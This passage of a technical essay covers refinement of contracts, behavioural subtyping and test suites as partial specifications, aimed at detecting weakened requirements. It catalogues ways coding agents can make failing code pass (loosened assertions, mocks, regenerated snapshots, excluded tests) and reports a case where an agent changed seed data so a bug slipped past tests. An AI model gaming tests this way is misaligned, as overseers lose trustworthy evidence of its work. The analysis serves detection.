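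Unimplementable contracts also make weakenings harder to interpret. If the old contract accepts no programs, any edit that makes it satisfiable weakens it by definition. For example, a programmer who finds both "equals 180" and "equals 181" in a contract is right to weaken it by deleting the incorrect clause.

### From Hoare's rules to the refinement calculus

The rule grew out of work on proving programs correct. In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation for stating that if a precondition holds before a program runs, a given condition will hold when it finishes. Under Hoare's "rules of consequence", such a statement remains true if the final condition is loosened or the precondition is tightened. A program that satisfies a contract therefore also satisfies any weaker one. Hoare noted that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that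 meets the same criterion of correctness. Statements in his notation apply only if the program terminates, which his axioms cannot prove.

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined a program's weakest precondition for a given postcondition as the condition that describes exactly those starting states from which the program is certain to terminate with the postcondition true. For a program that assigns an expression to a variable, substituting the expression for the variable in the postcondition gives the weakest precondition. If the program sets `result` to price − price × percent / 100 and the postcondition is `result` ≥ 0, the weakest precondition is price − price × percent / 100 ≥ 0. For any positive price, this means the percentage must be at most 100, so `apply_discount` needs its error check for percentages above 100.

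Dijkstra also stated a "Law of the Excluded Miracle": if the postcondition is "false", so is the weakest precondition, which means that no starting state can lead a program to an impossible result.

These weakest preconditions described programs. The refinement calculus put specifications and programs into a single language. *Program Refinement using a Universal Law* (Marsh, 1999) traces the calculus to Back in 1978 and to Morgan and Morris in the following decade. Morgan and colleagues define a weakest precondition for a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q. For any condition R, it requires that P holds and that every result that meets Q also meets R. A new contract refines an old one if, for every R, the old contract's weakest precondition implies the new contract's.

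Taking R to be Q gives the two conditions of the rule. The old contract's weakest precondition is then P, since every result that meets Q meets R. The new contract's weakest precondition is "P′ holds, and every result that meets Q′ meets Q". If P implies this, then P ⇒ P′ and (P ∧ Q′) ⇒ Q. Conversely, if both conditions hold, then for inputs that meet P, every result allowed by Q′ is also allowed by Q, so the new contract guarantees every R that the old one does.

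This derivation compares the contracts themselves, not the sets of programs that satisfy them, so it doesn't assume that any program satisfies the new contract. It therefore has to admit miracles, which is what Morgan and colleagues call specifications that break Dijkstra's law. The two definitions of refinement differ only when the new contract is unimplementable. Suppose the new contract requires a real square root for every input, and the old one requires double the input. No program satisfies the new contract, because negative numbers have no real square root, so it refines the old one under the definition based on accepted programs. It does not under weakest preconditions, because for an input of 4 it allows 2, while the old contract requires 8.

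In *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) treat both programs and specifications as contracts between agents, which are any parties that can act and make choices. Refinement orders all contracts in a lattice, meaning that any two contracts have a least contract above them both and a greatest one below them both. In *Test-Design through Abstraction*, Aichernig summarises this order, which has "abort" at the bottom and "magic" at the top, and shows that a single test also fits into it as a contract for one input. A program is correct if it refines its specification, so the same relation can compare a program with its specification or an old specification with a new one.

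### Systems that run indefinitely

A brake controller has no final result that a postcondition could describe. It reads sensors and sends commands for as long as the vehicle runs, so its contract has to cover whole histories of inputs and outputs. An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A about the controller's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour whenever the assumption holds. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give the definition of refinement for such contracts. With an old contract (A, G) and a new one (A′, G′), it requires:

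- A ⇒ A′;
- (A′ ⇒ G′) ⇒ (A ⇒ G).

This is the earlier rule in a different form. In a history where A is false, A ⇒ G is automatically true, so the second line holds. In a history where A is true, A′ is also true, so the second line reduces to G′ ⇒ G. Together, the two lines are equivalent to A ⇒ A′ and (A ∧ G′) ⇒ G.

Because the system is not supposed to terminate, we can't derive the coverage condition from termination as before. The definition requires A ⇒ A′ directly, so that any environment that suited the old component also suits its replacement.

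Narter and colleagues' example is an emergency-braking system whose supervisor stops the vehicle in urgent conditions and slows it after a warning. The supervisor also guarantees that the vehicle will always eventually move again. The case study they adapted assumed that urgent conditions and warnings would each always clear eventually, but the two could still alternate forever and keep the vehicle from ever moving. Narter and colleagues instead assume that moments with neither condition keep recurring. This stronger assumption makes the contract weaker, since the guarantee is unchanged, but under the original assumption the supervisor could not always keep its guarantee.

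Tools such as OCRA and AGREE verify refinement between contracts of this kind. The comparison becomes harder when a tool must first compute a whole system's contract from those of its components, because it must then eliminate internal signals, such as the speed command that the supervisor sends to the vehicle. Exact elimination can require exponential computation and can produce a formula outside the restricted language used for the contracts. Narter and colleagues' procedures stay within that language, and their results are always safe to use but sometimes stricter or looser than necessary.

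In one of their examples, an internal signal p starts true, and its next value always equals the current value of a signal q. The requirement is that p always equals a signal s. Without p, the exact requirement is that s starts true and its next value always equals the current value of q, but the procedure returns "false" because it examines only a limited window of time steps and doesn't look back to the previous step. If "false" became the new contract's assumption, A ⇒ A′ would fail for any realistic A, even where the exact assumption would have passed. A successful check with the approximate formulas can be trusted, but a failure may be due only to the approximation.

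A check can also run out of time. In one set of Boolean examples, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, eliminating six took 27 seconds, and eliminating eight took more than 600 seconds. A checker for such systems therefore needs a third answer, "not established", besides "refines" and "does not refine". If it reports "not established" as a weakening, it will flag some edits that did not weaken the specification.

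## Liskov's subtyping rules, applied to successive versions

The refinement rule compares two contracts for a single function. Larger pieces of code contain several functions that share stored data, and the programs that use them may depend on how that data changes between calls. Research on subtyping covers this case. In object-oriented programming, an object combines data with functions, called methods, that read or change it, and a type describes a kind of object. If one type is a subtype of another, its supertype, programs that expect an object of the supertype must also work with an object of the subtype. Those programs may be older than the subtype, just as code that uses a library may be older than the library's latest version.

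### What a subtype must preserve

Compilers check that a subtype has the right methods, with the right argument and return types. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives an example where this is not enough. A stack and a queue can both have methods `put`, which adds a number, and `get`, which removes one, so a compiler could accept either as a subtype of the other. But a stack's `get` returns the newest number and a queue's returns the oldest, so a program written for one is unlikely to work with the other.

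Liskov and Wing require that any property of a type's objects that can be proved from the type's specification also holds for objects of its subtypes. They consider only properties that rule out something bad, such as "the collection never exceeds its maximum size". Their definition does not cover a promise that the collection will eventually fill up.

They turn this requirement into rules that a programmer can check one at a time. Besides matching types, the main ones are:

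- precondition rule: the supertype method's precondition implies the subtype method's;
- postcondition rule: the subtype method's postcondition implies the supertype method's;
- exception rule: the subtype's method raises no kind of error that the supertype's method doesn't;
- invariant rule: the subtype's invariant implies the supertype's;
- constraint rule: the subtype's history constraint, which limits how an object may change over time, implies the supertype's.

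The first two rules resemble the coverage and results conditions of refinement. However, the postcondition rule lacks the guard P, so it raises false alarms when a programmer extends a method to new inputs. Leavens and Naumann include the guard in their definition.

The exception rule matters because the contract of `apply_discount` treated all errors alike. Suppose a new version raises an unrelated `DiscountError` where the old one raised `ValueError`. Callers that catch `ValueError` will crash, even though the function still rejects a 120% discount.

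A subtype may also store its data differently. In Liskov and Wing's main example, the supertype is a bag, an unordered collection of numbers whose `get` method may remove any of them. The subtype is a stack, which keeps its numbers in order and always removes the newest, as the bag's contract allows. The programmer supplies an abstraction function that translates each stack into a bag by ignoring the order, and the rules then apply to the translated values. According to Liskov and Wing, this function is typically the only interesting part of the proof.

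### A point that starts to move

The following class represents a point on a map. In version 1, it has no `move` method, and nothing changes a point after it is created.

```python
class Point:
    def __init__(self, x, y):
        self.x, self.y = x, y

    def distance(self):
        return (self.x**2 + self.y**2) ** 0.5

    def move(self, dx, dy):      # new in version 2
        self.x += dx
        self.y += dy
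```

Both versions give `distance` the same contract, which is to return the distance from the origin to the point's current position. The `move` method has no earlier contract to compare with. A tool that checks each method separately will therefore approve version 2.

Now suppose a delivery program charges 2 francs per kilometre:

```python
depot = Point(3, 4)
route = [depot]
fee = 2 * depot.distance()       # 10.0
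route[0].move(3, 4)
```

The names `depot` and `route[0]` refer to the same object (this is called aliasing). After the last line, the depot is at (6, 8), 10 kilometres from the origin, so the fee should be 20 francs, but it is still 10. The programmer was right to calculate the fee only once under version 1, because points never moved. Someone else then used the new method on the shared point.

The history constraint rules this out. Version 1's constraint is that a point has the same `x` and `y` at any two moments in a program's run. Liskov and Wing express such constraints as conditions on an earlier and a later state, which need not be consecutive. In another of their examples, a set that only grows, any number in the set at one moment must still be there at every later moment. To prove a constraint, the programmer shows that every method that can change the object respects it, including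 methods that only the subtype has, and `move` does not respect version 1's constraint.

Some changes to an object don't break its clients. Under Liskov and Wing's rules, a triple whose third number can change can be a subtype of an immutable pair, because users of the pair never see the third number. Likewise, version 2 of `Point` could add a colour that changes.

An agent also could not get `move` accepted by choosing a convenient abstraction function. If the function mapped every new point to the old point (0, 0), the mapped point would never move, so the constraint would hold. But the postcondition rule would then require `distance` to return 0 for every new point, and it returns 5 for (3, 4).

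### Losing a guarantee by removing a precondition

A new version can break a history property without adding any methods. In another of Liskov and Wing's examples, a window on a screen has a `move` method whose precondition allows only movements up and to the right, so a user can deduce that the window never moves left. A proposed subtype removes the precondition, so its windows can move in any direction. This change satisfies the precondition and postcondition rules, and it counts as a strengthening under the refinement rule because the method now works for more inputs, but the user's deduction is no longer true. Liskov and Wing point out that an earlier definition of subtyping, by America, would have allowed the new window.

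This doesn't contradict the theorem that a program keeps working when a refinement replaces one of its parts. If a program has the window to itself and obeys the old precondition, the window never moves left. The property fails only if another program sharing the window makes a call that the old precondition ruled out. Liskov and Wing considered such sharing because they were working with databases in which objects outlive the programs that create them and several users access the same object.

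Liskov and Wing offer two ways to protect history properties. In the first, the type's author states the constraint and users may rely only on what it states. In the second, users may deduce properties from the methods, as the window's user did. The second way requires the two types to have identical preconditions, and the programmer must explain any new method that changes the object as a sequence of calls to old methods. A stack's `swap_top`, which replaces the newest number, passes because it has the same effect as removing that number and adding another. The `move` method of `Point` fails because no sequence of version 1 methods moves a point.

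*Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints* (Liskov and Wing, 1999) keeps only the first approach, which makes the check simpler but leaves unstated properties unprotected. If the specification of `Point` never states that points stay where they are, version 2 passes even if clients assumed they do.

### Reading "subtype" as "next version"

The rules carry over to successive versions of the same code as follows:

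| Subtyping | Successive versions |
|---|---|
| supertype | old version |
| subtype | new version |
| program that uses the supertype | client written for the old version |
| abstraction function | translation from the new data format to the old |
| history constraint | tests over sequences of calls |

Leavens and Naumann come close to this reading when they discuss changes to code. If a programmer rewrites a method, for example to make it faster, and the new version still satisfies the unchanged contract, nobody has to verify the method's callers again.

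Leavens and Naumann (2015) give the modern formal account in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*. They study "supertype abstraction", which means reasoning about a method call from the supertype's contract alone, without knowing which subtype will run. They prove, for a Java-like language without parallel execution, that this reasoning is valid if and only if the subtypes meet their definition of behavioural subtyping.

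For successive versions, the "if" direction means that clients proved correct against the old contracts stay correct when the new contracts refine them. The "only if" direction means that if a new contract doesn't refine the old one, some possible client breaks, though the project may not contain such a client. For example, removing the error for percentages above 100 harms only callers that pass such percentages. A failed check therefore shows that the new contract guarantees less than the old one, but it doesn't show that any existing program has stopped working.

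Tests over sequences of calls need more care than the table suggests. A test for the constraint on `Point` could create a point, call its methods and check that `x` and `y` are unchanged. If the test was written for version 1, it doesn't call `move`, so it still passes on version 2 even though no one has edited it. To find the problem, someone has to add `move` to the test's sequence of calls.

The assumption that the old contract was right does not carry over from subtyping to successive versions. In subtyping, the supertype's contract sets the standard because existing programs rely on it, and a type that violates it is not a subtype. An old version's contract may contain a mistake or describe a policy that the shop has since abandoned. The cap on discounts breaks the postcondition rule, and so does correcting a wrong expected value.

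When two useful types are incompatible, Liskov and Wing suggest giving them a common supertype that guarantees less. A bag with a fixed maximum size and one with an adjustable maximum can both be subtypes of a bag whose maximum may or may not change. A common contract for the discount function could require only that the result lies between 0 and the price for percentages from 0 to 100. The versions with and without the cap both satisfy this contract, but so does the buggy version. A contract loose enough to allow every policy change may be too loose to catch the bug.

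### Specification inheritance in Eiffel and JML

Some languages automatically combine a subtype's contracts with its supertype's, a feature called specification inheritance. *Forcing Behavioral Subtyping Through Specification Inheritance* (Dhara and Leavens, 1996) explains that when a programmer adds a subtype, existing code may start to call its methods, and inheriting the old contracts avoids having to verify that code again. The slides *Support for Supertype Abstraction in JML* credit the idea to Wills's Fresco system and note that Meyer's language Eiffel has a form of it.

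In the Eiffel style, the language joins the two preconditions with "or" and the two postconditions with "and". If the parent's contract has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the child's has P′ and Q′, the child must satisfy this combined contract:

- precondition: P or P′;
- postcondition: Q and Q′.

P implies "P or P′", and "Q and Q′" implies Q, so the combined contract refines the parent's, whatever the child's author wrote.

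JML guards each postcondition so that it applies only to inputs that met its own precondition. Without the guards, combining the original and extended square-root contracts from the previous section would produce contradictory requirements for negative inputs. Subtypes also inherit invariants and history constraints (JML manual, *Specification Inheritance*). Leavens and Naumann prove that the guarded combination of two contracts is the weakest contract that refines both.

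Suppose a tool treats the new version of `apply_discount` as a child of the old one. An agent adds "percent ≤ 100" to the precondition and loosens the postcondition to "the result is not None". The combined precondition is the old one, because the agent's precondition accepts no additional inputs. The combined postcondition is also the old one, because the old postcondition already rules out None. If the tool compares the combined contract with the old one, it will report them as equivalent.

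The combination protects the requirement as long as the tool enforces it, since the buggy function still fails the combined contract. But a reviewer learns nothing about the edit from it, because every possible edit would pass. The combination also rules out legitimate changes such as the cap on discounts, because no function can satisfy both the old contract and the new one.

### Reporting the error

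*Behavioral Contracts and Behavioral Subtyping* (Findler, Latendresse and Felleisen, 2001) addresses how to enforce contracts on families of related classes. *Behavioral Software Contracts* (Findler, 2002) shows what goes wrong when tools combine the contracts first. Findler examined six tools that checked Eiffel-style contracts while Java programs ran, and all six joined the contracts with "or" and "and".

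One of Findler's examples is a small display for petrol-station staff. The parent class's `display` method requires a message shorter than the display's maximum size. A child class adds the prefix `>> ` to each message, so its precondition requires the message to be shorter still. This strengthens the precondition, which a subtype must not do. Findler set the maximum to 4 and passed the message "abc" to the child. The message met the parent's precondition but not the child's, so it passed the combined check. The child then added the prefix and called the parent's method with a message that was too long. The iContract tool blamed that second call and did not report the mismatch between the two contracts.

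The error can also surface much later. In another example, a parent class stores any positive number, while its child requires numbers above 10 and promises to return numbers above 10. A caller stores 5 in the child, which the combined precondition allows. The program fails only when someone reads the number back, possibly days later. The tool then reports a broken postcondition.

Findler proposes checking each contract as its author wrote it and adding a third kind of error, the hierarchy error, to the usual precondition and postcondition errors. When a program calls a method, the checker evaluates the two preconditions separately:

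| Parent's precondition | Child's precondition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | no error |
| false | false | the caller is at fault |
| true | false | hierarchy error: the child's author is at fault |
| false | true | the caller is at fault only if it uses the object as a parent |

When the method returns, a result that meets the child's postcondition but not the parent's is also a hierarchy error. Findler argues that checking for these errors takes little more computation than the combined check, which evaluates mostly the same conditions. But this checking happens only when the program calls the method, so it can't detect the mismatch in the display example until someone sends a message that meets one precondition but not the other. A tool that reviews an edit before the program runs would have to find such an input itself or prove that none exists.

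In an online discussion, an Eiffel user named Berend objected to related work by Findler and Felleisen. He argued that no precondition can be masked in Eiffel, because preconditions "can only be weakened". Eiffel programmers introduce a child's precondition with `require else`, which adds another way to satisfy the contract. Berend is right about the language. If the parent accepts all positive numbers and the child's author writes `require else` followed by "the number is above 10", the new condition formally adds nothing. But few people would write a condition they knew to be redundant, so the line probably reflects a misunderstanding that the programmer would want to know about.

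Leavens and Naumann see advantages in both approaches. Combining contracts guarantees a correct subtype with less writing, but contract writers must understand how the language builds the final contract. Checking contracts as written takes more work, but they know exactly which contract applies.

Only the second approach is useful for detecting weakened specifications. The detector must compare the old contract with the agent's text before any tool merges the two. It must also check for changes in inheritance. In Leavens and Naumann's running example, a class of number intervals inherits the contract of its `add` method from an interface called `IntSet` and states none of its own. If an agent deleted `implements IntSet` from the class declaration, `add` would no longer have to add anything, although the text of every contract would be unchanged. A detector can catch this by working out what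 each class inherits in the old and new versions, then comparing the results without combining them.

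## Test suites as partial specifications

In most projects, a detector of weakened requirements has only two versions of a test suite to compare. The refinement rule still applies because each test is a small contract.

### A test as a contract

The exact-value test for `apply_discount` amounts to this contract:

- precondition: price = 200 and percent = 10;
- postcondition: the result equals 180.

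Aichernig defines a simple test case in the same way, as a contract whose precondition allows a single input. The function's full contract refines the test case because it covers this input, since neither number is negative, and the only result it allows for it is 200 − 200 × 10 / 100 = 180.

In general, a specification refines each of its correct tests, and a correct program refines the specification. Refinement is transitive, so a correct program passes every correct test. *The role of slicing in test-driven development* (2024) points out that a programmer who tests `max()` with the inputs 2 and 1 has the general contract of a maximum in mind. But the test checks only that pair of inputs, so a function that always returns its first argument passes it.

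A test suite accepts the programs that pass all its tests. Adding a test can only shrink that set or leave it unchanged, so the suite never becomes weaker. Removing a test weakens the suite or leaves its strength unchanged. *Refinement and Test Case Generation in UTP* (Aichernig and He, 2007) reworks an earlier theory in a different formal framework, Unifying Theories of Programming. Both versions place tests, specifications and programs in one refinement order.

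A test with a single expected output is correct only if the specification allows no other output for that input. In one of Aichernig's examples, a program may return either 0 or 1. A careless derivation produces one test that requires 0 and another that requires 1 for the same input, and together they report an error in a correct program. The correct test accepts both values. When Aichernig's team checked 65 existing test cases for a safety-critical air-traffic voice network against a formal specification, they found 16 faults, almost all in different test cases.

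Because refinement is transitive, a new specification that refines the old one also refines every correct test of the old one, so those tests remain correct. *Off-line test selection with test purposes for non-deterministic timed automata* (2012) proves a parallel result for systems with timing requirements. A programmer who only adds requirements therefore never has to change a correct test. If an agent changes "equals 180" to "equals 185", either the old test was wrong, the shop has withdrawn a requirement, or the edit is a mistake.

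### Counting the accepted programs

Suppose a function f takes one of four inputs, 0 to 3, and returns a digit from 0 to 9. Each input has ten possible outputs, so there are 10⁴ = 10,000 such functions.

| Suite | Functions accepted |
|---|---|
| no tests | 10,000 |
| f(0) = 7 | 1,000 |
| f(0) ≥ 5 | 5,000 |
| f(0) = 7 and f(1) = 3 | 100 |
| f(0) = 7 and f(1) = 4 | 100 |

Requiring f(0) = 7 leaves the outputs for the other three inputs free, so the suite accepts 10³ = 1,000 functions. Relaxing the requirement to f(0) ≥ 5 weakens the suite, because it allows five values for f(0) and so accepts 5,000 functions, including the original 1,000.

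Changing the test f(1) = 3 to f(1) = 4 still leaves 100 functions that pass, but none of them passed the old suite, because f(1) cannot be both 3 and 4. The two suites are therefore incomparable. A tool that looks only for pure weakenings would miss this edit, since the new suite does not accept everything the old one did. A refinement check flags the edit, whether or not it is justified, because the new suite accepts functions that the old one rejected.

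Counting the functions each suite accepts is also not enough to compare them, because a suite that accepts fewer functions can still accept some that the other rejects. Suppose an agent replaces f(0) = 7 and f(1) = 3 with four tests: f(0) ≥ 5, f(1) = 3, f(2) = 5 and f(3) = 1. The new suite has twice as many tests and accepts only 5 functions instead of 100. But the old suite rejected 4 of those 5, because they return something other than 7 for the input 0.

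### Deleted tests and looser assertions

Edits to a real suite can change the precondition, the postcondition or the set of tests that run:

| Edit | What changes | Usual effect on the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or skip a test | a whole contract disappears | weakening |
| Loosen an assertion or widen a tolerance | postcondition | weakening |
| Rewrite an expected value or regenerate a snapshot | postcondition | incomparable |
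| Remove inputs or add a filter | precondition | weakening |
| Replace inputs, fixtures or seed data | precondition | incomparable |
| Replace the code under test with a mock | the test no longer runs the program | weakening |
| Exclude tests in the runner's configuration | whole contracts disappear | weakening |

Deleting a test does not weaken the specification if the remaining tests imply the deleted one. For example, a test that requires f(0) ≥ 5 is redundant if another requires f(0) = 7. Skipping a test has the same effect as deleting it, although its text stays in the file. A conditional skip removes the requirement only in some environments. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), a study of tests for database systems, most skips occurred because the environment did not meet the test's requirements, such as a specific operating system.

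Loosening an assertion weakens the postcondition, as when "is not None" replaces "equals 180", and so does widening a tolerance. If the exact-value test allows a difference of 0.01 and an agent raises this to 200, the test accepts every result from −20 to 380, including the buggy function's 20. Some tolerances do need widening, though. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects a program that returns 1.3334, although that result is accurate enough for the program's users.

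Staats and colleagues compare oracles by their power to detect faults. For a given program and set of tests, oracle A is at least as powerful as oracle B if B passes every test that A passes. Adding assertions never reduces an oracle's power, but replacing one assertion with another can produce an oracle that is incomparable with the original, meaning neither is at least as powerful as the other. In their example, a program sets either `x` or `y` to a wrong value depending on its input, so an oracle that checks only `x` and one that checks only `y` each catch a fault the other misses.

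Their relation holds for one program at a time, so a tool that runs both versions of a test only on the current code can miss a weakened test. The repaired `apply_discount` passes both "equals 180" and "is not None", so the two tests count as equally powerful on it. They differ only on a faulty program. Refinement avoids this by comparing the tests over all possible programs.

An updated assertion can be too loose without being weaker than the one it replaces. When a count changed from 2 to 3, Google's repair tool FlowAgent proposed replacing "equals 2" with "greater than 2". The new assertion rejects 2 but accepts 3 and every larger count, so neither assertion implies the other. The same is true of "equals 2" and the correct update, "equals 3". A tool that compares only the old and new versions therefore classifies both edits the same way. Detecting that "greater than 2" is too loose also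 requires the correct update.

An assertion's form is also a poor guide to its strength. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that handles mail rules. The test required a result of 0, a call count of 0 and a list of two messages. All three assertions compare exact values, yet they would still pass if the function's entire body were `return 0`.

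### Fewer inputs, easier inputs and filters

An agent can leave every assertion alone and weaken the suite through its inputs. Suppose one test runs `apply_discount` on three rows of data:

| Price | Percentage | Expected result | Buggy function returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 180 | 20 |
| 80 | 25 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the agent deletes the first two rows, the buggy function passes. The remaining assertion is as exact as before, but the precondition has shrunk from three inputs to one. If the agent instead replaces the first two rows with other prices at 50%, the number of rows stays the same and the buggy function still passes. The new suite is incomparable with the original, because it drops two inputs but covers new ones.

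A property-based test states a general rule with an explicit precondition, and a tool checks the rule on generated inputs. *PROGRESS* (Mo, Ulfat and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as "for all inputs, precondition implies postcondition". In jqwik, a property-based testing tool for Java, the programmer writes the precondition with `Assume.that(...)` and the postcondition with assertions. The tool discards any input that violates the precondition.

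An agent that adds the assumption `percent == 50` therefore narrows the precondition, just as adding the same line to a written contract would. If the percentages are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and equally likely, the tool discards about 99% of the generated pairs. An assumption that no input satisfies makes the property vacuous. *Etna* (2026), a platform for evaluating such tools, gives the example of inserting a key into a binary search tree, which keeps its keys in order. The property requires the tree to be valid after the insertion only if it was valid before, so it is vacuously true for every invalid tree.

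A property can also go unchecked without anyone weakening it. Mo and colleagues selected 150 properties with preconditions that are hard to satisfy. Running alone, jqwik found inputs that met all the preconditions for only 18 of them, so it never reached the assertions in the other 132. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) warns that discarding many inputs can also skew the remaining tests, because the tool may discard some kinds of input far more often than others.

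Some tools report an error when a filter rejects too many generated inputs. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) describes a test generator that tries each new property ten times in jqwik and drops it if, for example, jqwik reports this error. This protects against filters that reject nearly everything, but an agent can narrow a test without a filter. If it changes the input generator to produce only the values the filter would accept, the tool discards nothing and raises no error, yet the test checks the same narrowed contract.

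### The agent that changed the seed data

A test's inputs often come from outside the test file. Fixtures set up the objects and files that a test needs, and seed data fills the database before the tests run. Suppose a test checks, for every product in a shop's database, that the customer pays the price less the discount. If someone edits the seed data so that every product has a 50% discount, the buggy `apply_discount` passes, although the test's text is unchanged.

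*Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts* (Wahl, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote most of the code for a system that handled money. Its instructions forbade any change to the test suite unless Wahl had approved a written plan. The agent did not change the tests, and they all passed, but someone testing the application by hand then noticed that some amounts were wrong.

Wahl asked the agent to review its history and explain how the bug had got past the suite. The agent replied that it had modified the seed data. The tests still ran every scenario, but the data no longer included the cases in which the bug appeared. When Wahl restored the old data, the suite failed. Wahl then fixed the bug and added the seed data to the list of files the agent must not change.

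The failure after the restoration is good evidence that the seed data had hidden the bug, but it doesn't show why the agent changed the data. Wahl doesn't consider the edit deceptive, because the agent explained it as soon as he asked and nothing in its instructions said that the seed data was part of the tests.

In contract terms, the seed data is part of each test's precondition. If the database contains these records, the program must produce these results. A tool that compares only test files would have found two identical suites. Wahl lists other things that affect whether a test passes, including database schemas, environment variables, feature flags, timeouts and the functions that tests use to make assertions. He argues that nobody can complete such a list in advance, and his own list of protected files grew only after the bug appeared.

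### Mocks, snapshots and runner configuration

A mock replaces part of a program during a test and returns prepared answers. Suppose a `checkout` function calls `apply_discount` and adds 10 francs for delivery. Its test expects a total of 190 for a price of 200 and a discount of 10 percent. The buggy discount function makes the total 30, so the test fails. If an agent replaces `apply_discount` with a mock that returns 180, the test passes.

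The mock adds the precondition that the discount function returns 180. This is a reasonable way to test `checkout` separately, but the suite is weaker unless another test checks `apply_discount`. If the agent puts the same mock into the exact-value test for `apply_discount`, the test only compares 180 with 180 and passes for every program, even though its assertion hasn't changed.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents add mocks in a larger share of their test commits than other contributors do, and cautions that a passing test with mocks is reliable only if the mocks match the real code. A mock can also check requirements, such as "the program must call the payment service exactly once". *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that agents often removed test failures by weakening or dropping these checks. Without a mock, however, a test depends on the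 real component and may fail when someone changes it.

Snapshot tests take their expected output from the program itself. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tests work in Jest, a testing tool for JavaScript. The first run saves the program's output, such as the structure of a web page, and later runs compare new output with the saved copy. If the two differ, the developer either fixes the program or has Jest replace the saved copy. Jest detects that the outputs differ, but not which one is correct.

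Regenerating a snapshot is therefore the same kind of edit as changing "equals 180" to whatever the program now returns. The new test is incomparable with the old one, whether the new output is right or wrong. Reviewers may struggle to tell whether the output is right, because snapshots can be long. In one example from Fujita and colleagues, a test that moves a slider has a snapshot of about 250 lines. In their survey of practitioners, 28.3% named large results as a difficulty in reviewing or interpreting snapshots.

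When an agent deletes a snapshot file, the snapshot assertion accepts any output on the next run, because Jest saves the current output without checking it. The saved output then becomes the requirement for later runs. A detector that inspects only the final files finds an ordinary regenerated snapshot.

The test runner's configuration determines which tests enforce the specification. One line that excludes a directory has the same effect as deleting every test in it. The exclusion leaves the test files unchanged, but a detector can catch it by comparing the lists of tests that the runner executed before and after the edit.

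### Refactorings that only look like weakening

A refactoring changes how code is written without changing what it does. A programmer might move the assertion of the exact-value test into a helper function so that other tests can share it:

```python
def check_price(price, percent, expected):
    assert apply_discount(price, percent) == expected

def test_exact_value():
    check_price(200, 10, 180)
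```

The suite accepts exactly the same programs as before, but the measure Milanese and colleagues used would count this test as having lost its last assertion.

Other rules based on the text fail in similar ways. Jhanglani and colleagues graded `assertTrue(x > 5)` as strong and `assertTrue(variable)` as weak. If a programmer stores the result of `x > 5` in a variable and asserts that instead, the grade falls although the requirement is the same. Their classifier could not classify 11.58% of the assertions in agents' tests, compared with 1.46% in human tests, so a comparison of the two groups also depends on how each writes its assertions.

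Deleting an assertion does not always weaken a test. In an example from Aichernig, a test of a minimum function uses two equal numbers, x and y, and requires the result to equal both. Without the comparison with y, the test still accepts the same results, because any result that equals x also equals y.

Helpers can also hide real weakenings. If an agent changes `== expected` to `is not None` inside `check_price`, every test that calls the helper becomes weaker, but the diff shows no edits to those tests. A detector should therefore inline the helper's code in each test before comparing the old and new versions. Inlining also shows that the original move into the helper was harmless.

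In *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (2015), Parsai, Murgia and colleagues show how refactoring tests can weaken them. They split one test of employees' pay into three and deliberately included a copying mistake, so that the test for managers required at least 1,500 instead of 2,500. All the tests passed before and after the split, and coverage stayed at 100%. But the old suite had detected one of two errors planted in the program, and the new suite detected neither. When they applied the same method to real refactorings in an open-source project, the number of detected errors did not change.

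### Why no tool can compare every pair of tests

For the function with four inputs and ten outputs, a tool could run both suites on all 10,000 possible functions. This is impossible for `apply_discount`. If its two arguments are 64-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and far more possible functions. A tool must instead reason about the text of the tests, and no method of doing so works for every pair of suites.

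The reason is that a test can contain any code. Let M be any program that takes no input, and let the old test be `assert f(0) == 7`. Now f may return any whole number, and an agent replaces the test with this one:

```python
def test_new():
    n = f(1)
    if halts_within(M, n):    # run M for at most n steps
        return                # the test passes
    assert f(0) == 7
```

If M never halts, the new test always reaches the old assertion, so every function that passes the new test also passes the old one. If M halts after 1,000 steps, a function with f(1) = 1,000 and f(0) = 8 passes the new test and fails the old one. The new test therefore refines the old one exactly when M never halts.

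A tool that always gave the right answer about refinement would therefore determine whether any given M halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The comparison is undecidable even though `halts_within` always finishes.

Hardly anyone writes tests like this, and a tool can easily compare two assertions that contain only constants. But the result means that every tool must sometimes give a wrong answer or, at best, "not established".

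It is easier to show that an edit to a test allows new programs to pass than to show that it doesn't. One program that passes the new test and fails the old one is enough, and a tool can confirm this by running both tests on it. The buggy `apply_discount` is such a program for the change to "is not None". If a long search finds no such program, one may still exist unless the tool has tried every possibility.

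### Flaky tests

All of these comparisons depend on each test either accepting a program or rejecting it. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. It has no single set of accepted programs, so the definition of refinement doesn't apply to it directly.

*Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) calls a test "theoretically flaky" if it could both pass and fail on the same code, and "practically flaky" if it has done so in repeated runs. Of the 17 properties it collected for testing statistical models, 14 were theoretically flaky. The range test for `apply_discount` can also be theoretically flaky. If a faulty program returns a negative number only for a price of 13 and a percentage of 77, the test fails only when the tool generates that pair.

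Flakiness may be normal in large test suites. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) reports that most system tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, are somewhat flaky if repeated often enough. It therefore measures how often each test fails instead of labelling it flaky or not. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) advises researchers to assume that all tests are flaky.

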